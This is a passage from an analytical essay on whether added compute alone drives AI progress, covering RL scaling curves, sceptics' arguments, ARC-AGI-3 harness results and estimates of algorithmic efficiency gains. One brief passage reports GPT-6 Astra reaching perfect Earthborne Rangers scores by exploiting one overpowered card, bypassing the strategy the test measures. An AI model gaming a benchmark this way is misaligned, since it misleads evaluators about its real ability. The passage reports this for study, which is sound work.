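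All of these curves measure success on problems like those in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems and tested them on other kinds of task as well. Both models improved at maths, but on many of the other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Fitted curves also forecast later performance more reliably for some subjects and training mixtures than for others.

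Cheng and colleagues also have evidence on whether RL creates abilities or draws out ones the model already has. After RL, the models usually succeeded more often in a single attempt but solved a smaller share of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. This is what one would expect if RL makes a model rely on the methods it already used most and drop rarer ones that sometimes worked.

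On BoxNet, a task that a Qwen model almost never solved before reinforcement learning (RL), the training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In a separate comparison on 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't have found those methods, so it is still debated whether RL teaches models new ones.

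### More RL or longer thinking?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, estimated how much each of the two new uses of compute improves models. OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of the model's scores on AIME, an American maths competition. One showed the score rising with RL compute and the other with inference compute. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold increase.

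Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line was half as steep, Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart for o3 roughly matched this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

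In October 2025, Ord concluded that developers would soon be unable to scale up reinforcement learning (RL) without greatly increasing their total training compute. When RL uses 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of its model Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Further progress would then have to come mainly from longer thinking, which takes extra compute for every answer.

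The estimate rests on little data, mostly one company's charts for one kind of maths test. The slope also may not be a fixed property of RL. Khatri and colleagues found that RL recipes differ both in their performance ceilings and in how quickly they approach them, so a better recipe could change the slope.

The gains from RL and from longer thinking are hard to separate. Ord himself argues that the main benefit of RL is that it teaches models to make good use of long chains of reasoning. A model without this training would gain much less from a hundred times more thinking, so part of the improvement shown in the inference chart comes from RL.

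The cost comparison also depends on how many people use the model. Under Ord's rule, scaling up RL tenfold improves a model about as much as tripling inference. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on RL and $1 billion a year on inference. Scaling up RL tenfold costs an extra $180 million once, while tripling inference costs an extra $2 billion every year. RL is then the better purchase despite its flatter curve, and Ord accepts that early RL was, for this reason, a good deal.

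Longer thinking has turned out to be more affordable than some people feared. In January 2026, the podcast host Wiblin argued in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that longer thinking might account for more than half of the previous year's gains and was making AI uneconomical. By July he had partly withdrawn the argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had analysed tasks that models complete successfully and found that the AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Models were writing far more largely because people were giving them bigger tasks. The analysis covers one benchmark and addresses only whether longer thinking is affordable, so Ord's exchange rate could still be right.

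### A return to research?

Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview with Patel. The title of the episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, describes a move "from the age of scaling to the age of research". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he dates the first age of research from 2012 to 2020, the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and a return to research from 2026.

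Sutskever's emphasis had changed since the NeurIPS talk. He now complained that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a problem that more text of the same kind might not fix. He has a stake in this view because he runs Safe Superintelligence, which has far less money than OpenAI and needs research ideas to matter.

His timing looked poor within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. By December, many programmers were leaving it to do substantial projects alone. Wiblin could see no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). The best explanation he had found was that developers had put more data and compute into their models, and that scaling and RL had worked again.

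That counters the claim that progress would stall, but it does little to address the complaint about generalisation. Coding is especially suitable for RL because programs can check code automatically, and the laboratories had concentrated on it. Wiblin himself points to much weaker results on messier work. A Stockholm café that Andon Labs put under AI management went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months. The uneven transfer that Cheng and colleagues found also fits Sutskever's complaint.

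### The pace since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into a single scale, so it can still measure progress after models have mastered the older tests. According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and then two to three times faster from the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 until at least July 2026. He notes that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. In Epoch AI's own comparison, which used data up to December 2025, the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

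On any of these readings, models kept improving. But the index doesn't separate the contributions of pretraining, RL, longer thinking and better recipes. Bigger training runs can't explain much of the improvement in the first year of the faster period, because most of the leading models still used no more than three times GPT-4's compute.

Pretraining seems to have become important again in 2026. With Claude Mythos, Anthropic's own version of the index rose about as much in three months as it previously would have in six. Wiblin attributes the jump to Anthropic training a new and much larger model from scratch, rumoured to have five times as many parameters as the earlier Opus models. Progress returned to its old rate over the next two months, as one would expect after a one-off increase in size.

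Wiblin stresses that this explanation rests on few data points. Even if the rumour were true, it would not establish how much compute Anthropic used. Training a model with five times the parameters takes five times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, but 25 times if Anthropic also increased the text in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

OpenAI also went back to larger training runs, as Epoch AI had predicted in September 2025. Epoch AI reasoned that RL compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of all training compute, and could then keep growing only if the total grew too. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used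 to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans for 400,000 chips.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without saying how much each contributed. Longer thinking doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Minutes are only a rough guide to compute, though, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each token.

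Meta has been more specific about pretraining, but its claim is about the training recipe rather than added compute. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months spent rebuilding the company's architecture, optimiser and data. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed to reach the same capabilities.

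Meta also reports that Muse Spark's success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of its RL training steps, including on tasks outside the training set. The middle of Khatri's S-shaped curve rises in the same way, so Muse Spark's success rate could still level off with more training.

There are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Calculating it from the number of chips also requires the length of the training run and the chips' utilisation, and OpenAI gave neither in its announcement. Outsiders can see that developers are building larger clusters and that their models are improving, but they can't plot training compute against capability the way they could for earlier generations.

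### Does a new use of compute count as scaling?

A defender of scaling can see the whole episode as a success. Reasoning models learn from their own attempts and search through possible solutions before they answer, and learning and search are the two methods Sutton favoured. When pretraining began to deliver too little improvement for the compute it used, developers moved compute to a stage where it improved models more, and later they returned to bigger models as well. On this view, equating scaling with pretraining alone defines it too narrowly.

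A critic can reply that the enthusiasts of 2020 didn't predict this. The curves Branwen extrapolated didn't show that a small amount of RL on checkable problems would match the gains from ten times more pretraining. Researchers had to discover that, and then work out which training recipes stayed stable and had a high limit on performance. If every such discovery counts as scaling, it is hard to imagine what result could count against the thesis.

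The critic has the stronger case on the dominance claim, at least for the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5, when the best models improved a great deal with little growth in their training compute. Experiment compute did grow, and that may have allowed researchers to find the new methods. The defender's case is stronger on predictability, because RL also turned out to have usable scaling curves, though only over short ranges so far. The sufficiency claim remains unsettled because people can still disagree about whether reasoning models were a major new idea. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who hadn't learned the method would have spent $202 million on a model that one who had could train for $22 million.

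## Why do some researchers think no amount of compute will suffice?

Many AI researchers think compute is not enough for advanced AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. People could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The question also didn't specify an amount of compute, and someone who expects AGI from today's methods plus one modest invention could reasonably answer "unlikely".

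Of the respondents who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority did not expect neural networks alone to be enough. AAAI published these results in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models appeared, and opinions may have changed since.

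According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the researchers who led the study also named gaps in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of particular past events, causal reasoning and contact with the real world. Several of these gaps are central to the best-known arguments against scaling.

### Errors that remain after scaling

Marcus thinks scaling improves the wrong thing. In March 2022 he argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands what the words are about. He also compared the laws to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed.

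By February 2025, Marcus could test his view on Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When he tried it, Grok 3 confidently described a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. He concluded that developers were not solving the core problems of unreliability, hallucination (presenting made-up things as fact) and occasionally absurd reasoning. He wrote that scaling might be part of the solution, but that a trustworthy AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas".

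A few mistakes show that Grok 3 was unreliable, but they don't show whether it was more reliable than Grok 2. As with GPT-4.5, someone who believes in scaling should have expected only a modest gain, because 15 times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable error.

The best reply to Marcus is that an AI can become far more useful without becoming error-free. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, while one with 99.9% accuracy per step completes 90%. If errors keep getting rarer, models will take on longer tasks even as people still find embarrassing mistakes. Marcus's conclusion holds only if some kind of error stops declining as compute grows, and examples from one model can't establish that.

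Marcus expected longer thinking to help for a while, mainly in maths and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data. He doubted it would work well on open-ended real-world problems. Gautam Mukunda makes a similar distinction in an October 2026 Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He thinks AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, maths and weather forecasting, and weaker where results are slow or messy.

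In those favourable fields, progress has gone well past the "mild improvements" that Marcus saw in 2025. Mukunda cites OpenAI's claim that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, the company had described its models as good at grade-school maths.

Slow feedback doesn't always mean that AI lacks an ability, though. Curing cancer, Mukunda's example, requires experiments on living systems that take years, and even a perfect reasoner would have to wait for the results. Tasks such as writing well or running a business are more of a problem for the claim that compute is enough, because people learn to do them without quick, clear scoring, and RL has little to learn from without it.

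### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's AI chief, publicly mocked Marcus's 2022 article when it came out. He has since become a prominent critic of language models himself, for a different reason than Marcus's.

LeCun begins his argument by comparing a language model with a small child, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which at 3 bytes each is 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If vision delivers 2 megabytes per second to the brain, the child has taken in about 100 terabytes (115 before rounding).

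So the child has already received more data than the model, and much of it concerns how objects move, fall and block each other. LeCun infers that a system may answer fluently, write code and analyse difficult texts without understanding how physical things behave. He thinks more text and compute may not be enough to close that gap.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people condense what they know when they write it down. Blind children also learn how objects behave without those 100 terabytes of visual data.

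The claim that compute is enough also doesn't require the data to be text. Developers can use more compute to train neural networks on video or let them act in simulations. LeCun himself favours learning through simulation and interaction to build a "world model", which predicts how the surroundings will change. His disagreement with believers in scaling therefore depends on whether known methods can learn such a model from the right data, and counting bytes can't show whether they can.

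AAAI adds that passive video isn't enough either, because it doesn't teach an agent how it should act, whereas an agent that acts can test and revise its ideas about causes. It considers a body sufficient for this ability but "not strictly necessary", and so far it sees no intrinsic obstacle to embodied agents performing at human level. This fits the possibility that simulated worlds could supply much of what text lacks, if developers can make them realistic enough.

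### Learning after training

Some people cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of language models, but in a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that these models imitate what people write instead of learning from what happens when they act. An animal tries things, sees the results and adjusts throughout its life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. Sutton expects systems that keep learning from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human text, much as his essay describes general methods overtaking hand-built knowledge.

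Someone who thinks compute is enough can answer that RL is already learning from experience, although it happens before release. After release, a model can still write notes about what worked and read them later. If these notes work well enough, fixed parameters may not matter much.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models improve over repeated games of Earthborne Rangers, which they played up to 30 times. The game is fairly obscure and almost entirely card-based, so neither memorised strategies nor weak vision should explain the results. The models had the rulebook, could keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with practice, and all scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

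The models didn't even learn to avoid the game's main form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens each in-game day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round this way, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more explicit guide later helped more. Epoch AI took the results as a sign that extra inference compute doesn't overcome every weakness.

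Newer models soon did better. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models since GPT-6 Astra, released in September, have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the top ones. Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. Earlier models had used the same card without working out its full potential, though the best human player in the study had also found the trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it bypasses much of the strategy the test is supposed to measure.

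A model may score high because it learned from practice or because it played better from the start, so Epoch AI compares runs of ten games with runs of only two. At the time of an outside audit in July, the extra games made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3.

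The auditor, Generality Labs, thought the set-up held models back, for instance by not warning them before the software summarised their earlier play. Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. It also tried 18 games per run, but stopped because the extra games had little effect. So learning from notes has improved, but mostly through better models rather than longer practice with the same one.

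These models fall short of what Sutton has in mind because their parameters never change. Notes may be enough for a model to improve over ten games, but it is still unclear whether they would be enough for a job that takes a person years to master.

### Learning a new skill quickly

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system picks up skills it wasn't prepared for, rather than by the usual scores on particular tasks. A developer can make a model good at almost any single task by training it on enough examples, so a high score may mostly reflect how much preparation the model had. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from his foundation, ARC Prize, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, no amount of compute will produce AGI if compute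 only adds skills one at a time.

The natural reply is that training on enough different tasks may teach a model to learn quickly. Branwen similarly predicted that more sophisticated behaviour would emerge from training on varied data. The ARC-AGI tests are a good way to check this, because their puzzles are easy for people and unlike most training data.

On ARC-AGI-1, the first of the series, language models' scores rose from almost zero in 2020 to about 98% in 2026. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark, in March 2026. The model enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on both the levels it solves and how many actions it uses compared with people. At release, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%.

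GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. Both set-ups used the same model and games but different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the test and controls what the model can remember.

In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

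OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. People had collectively solved every game, but individual players often struggled.

ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. The Standard result is better for comparing models, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

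The Adapter result seems at least as relevant to Chollet's question, because human players keep their memory between moves, and so do the AI systems people use. With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

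Astra also wrote down compact rules for how objects in a game interacted and used them to plan its moves. This bears on LeCun's argument because it amounts to building a small world model. The games are much simpler than the physical world, though, with deterministic mechanics and a fixed goal in each. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### More compute, or a new method?

The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores supports the sufficiency claim only if added compute caused it. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

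| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Very high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Adapter than at the highest setting without it, and it cost less to run. No available amount of extra thinking made up for the lost memory, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from a change of method.

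The most successful run in the Standard column was also the cheapest. Reasoning more before each action probably helped Astra avoid many useless actions. Price is only a rough guide to inference compute, but these results don't show that spending more in total would have raised the score.

OpenAI already used both of the Adapter's memory features in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, before trying them on ARC-AGI-3, so the Adapter isn't the new idea that sceptics say is missing, either. Someone who thinks compute is enough can fairly call these features ordinary engineering around a model that already had the ability.

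The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is harder to explain, because the Standard harness can't explain a difference between two models that both used it. Astra's record-sized training run may account for part of the rise, but outsiders would need scores from several models trained with the same recipe and different amounts of compute to separate the effect of compute from that of changes in the recipe. Another possible cause follows from Chollet's objection. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, part of its score reflects preparation, and its skill may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

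The Earthborne Rangers results have the same weakness as evidence. Epoch AI thinks focused training would plausibly improve play at such games and that AI companies hadn't made it a priority. Leading models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a much better-known card game. According to Epoch AI, they went from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within months. They still win at most 20% at the hardest. These results are evidence against the idea that AI progress had stalled, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

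### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

ARC Prize made one of the clearest predictions, which turned out to be wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that an AI that could solve the games would still need many more actions than a person. It now says that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

Marcus's financial forecast has also done badly so far. In February 2025 he told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". It didn't come soon, though it could still come. In October 2026 Mukunda put the expected capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for the year at roughly $760 billion.

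Marcus was right that adding data and chips to pretraining wouldn't be enough for AGI in the short term. Developers had to find other uses for compute. Even ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted by The Next Web, says that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus's forecast that reasoning models would do best in maths and coding has also held up fairly well. Models have succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 too, but its games also have clear rules and goals.

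LeCun's and Sutton's main predictions remain untested. Nobody has shown whether known methods could learn a full model of the physical world from enough video and simulation, or whether, over years of work, notes could replace lasting changes to a model's parameters. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation, which ARC-AGI-3 does not cover.

The strongest sceptical view, that no amount of compute will ever suffice, is especially hard to test. Building one AGI with known methods would refute it, but no failed training run could prove it, because a larger run might still succeed.

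## How much of past progress came from better methods and data?

Outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement came from added compute and how much from better methods and data. For earlier models, researchers have tried to separate the two by estimating how fast the compute multiplier grows. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because they measure different things.

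### Two ways to estimate the multiplier

The simpler way to measure this is to pick a score and find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. It found a gain equivalent to multiplying compute by 2 to 5 each year.

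Estimates of this progress depend heavily on the score used as the target. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Over a year, those rates would cut the compute needed by factors of about 3 and 250,000. Few models reach a high score, so one unusual case can determine the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million.

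The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, uses a formula of this kind:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and b is the quality of the recipe. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points, and this year's models score 5 points more than last year's at equal compute. Those 5 points are worth half of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale, or about 3.2 times the compute. If tenfold compute adds only 5 points, the same improvement is worth 10 times the compute. A small error in k therefore changes the estimate a lot, and the main analysis estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

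### Why the estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They fitted a model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the original 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With updated data, the interval widened to 1.5 to 64 times a year.

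The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute used to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Multiplier per year |
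|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | All training | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the figure of 3 leaves out everything after pretraining, including the roughly tenfold saving that came with reasoning models.

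MIRI also measures only how quickly later developers can match an existing result with less compute. Those developers know the result is possible, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer at the frontier has neither advantage, so its methods may improve more slowly.

Training compute also leaves out what a model costs to run. MIRI points to two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. But it writes so many more tokens in its answers that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

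MIRI's range is also shaky. The individual trends behind it run from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The median is 16, and 60 is a rounded average with subjective weights. A commenter on the post thought a method with such scattered results couldn't be reliable, and suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which reputedly used a lot of compute inefficiently, were causing the scatter. When MIRI dropped both, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16. MIRI and the commenter then made similar forecasts for the following year, a 20-fold saving and about a 13-fold saving respectively.

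*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection to the statistical approach. Ho's 2024 model treats all developers at a given date as having equally good software, which they don't. Suppose a skilled team trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a less skilled team trains one with 10^25, and the two models are equally good. In a fit that ignores skill, the tenfold compute would appear to add nothing, and almost all the improvement from one year to the next would be attributed to software. If the teams with the most compute are also the most skilled, the fit would instead overstate the contribution of compute and understate that of software.

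Experiments that keep the method fixed avoid this problem. Whitfill compared the 2024 study with such experiments and estimated that it overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would make the halving time about six years instead of eight months. He calls this only a first pass, and his later estimate with two colleagues was again about 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

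### Looking for the improvements themselves

If the recipe became thousands of times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible and measure how much each contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do this for 2012–2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho's 2024 study implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over that period.

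They began with ablations, experiments that take one component out of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Starting from a small modern transformer, they swapped the activation function, the way the network marks word positions, the normalisation that keeps its numbers in a stable range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Each modern choice reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the move to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

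Some improvements were hard to test in this set-up, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other studies. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, contributed a factor of about 2, better datasets perhaps 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. Even with these included, the total improvement was only 76 times, about 290 times smaller than Ho's figure.

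They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. To match the loss a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the loss a transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. In the first version of the study, from November 2025, these figures were 6.3 and 26.

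The advantage grew because the transformer's curve is steeper. On the fitted curves, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only about 14% of the LSTM's.

### When the multiplier grows with compute

The switch to transformers was a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grew with compute. Such improvements make it hard to separate the contribution of compute from that of ideas. Suppose an old and a new recipe score the same at 10^20 FLOP, but above that, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old recipe and 12 with the new one.

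| Training compute | Old recipe's score | New recipe's score | Compute the old recipe needs to match the new one | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | 0 | 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 60 | 10^26 | 10 |
| 10^30 | 100 | 120 | 10^32 | 100 |

A developer that moves from the old recipe at 10^25 to the new one at 10^30 gains 70 points. Extra compute alone would have added 50, and the new recipe alone 10. The remaining 10 points require both, so there is no right way to divide them between compute and the recipe.

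Suppose the developer adopts the new recipe at 10^25 and spends the next decade only buying chips. The multiplier rises from 10 to 100 when measured against the old recipe, which looks like steady progress in algorithms, but stays the same when measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues describe a real example in which the multiplier for a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't change relative to an ordinary transformer.

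Economists usually write capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, and they attribute any gains that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, even if automated researchers kept finding better algorithms.

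Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, the correction of Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The original and corrected rules give similar results near the sizes Kaplan tested, but the original wastes more as compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at compute budgets typical of notable models in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), switching from LSTMs to transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. Correcting Kaplan's rule added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and Ho's estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large. The first version of the study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain. In both versions, two scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that without them, the efficiency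 multiplier grew only about 9% a year.

On this account, much of the progress that researchers had attributed to many separate inventions came from a few that became more valuable as developers bought more chips. This supports the claim that compute dominates, because most of the efficiency gain would not have appeared without more compute. But the compute would have achieved much less without the transformer.

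### The extrapolation

The weakness of the 352-fold estimate is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so estimating the gain at 2023 budgets means extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody trained an LSTM near that scale, so the saving is relative to a hypothetical model.

Small errors in slope become large ones over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% up or down, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Slopes also vary with the set-up. The transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained has an exponent of 0.093, while Hoffmann and colleagues, with different text and tokens, measured 0.154. The LSTM might look better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time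 on LSTMs. All the final experiments took three days on eight chips, so someone with more compute could improve on them fairly easily.

I therefore trust the direction of the result more than the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the study shows "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong, which seems too strong for a comparison of such small models.

Other work also finds that some improvements depend on scale, though not always the same ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted improvements into those that need scale and those that don't, then tested them on a small model. Those classed as independent of compute helped at every scale they tested. Those classed as dependent on compute, all of which directly change the attention mechanism, did nothing or made the small model slightly worse. A small trial could therefore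 lead a team to discard a method that would have helped in its final run.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant 2x gain, but one later study estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Those two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

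### The case for better data

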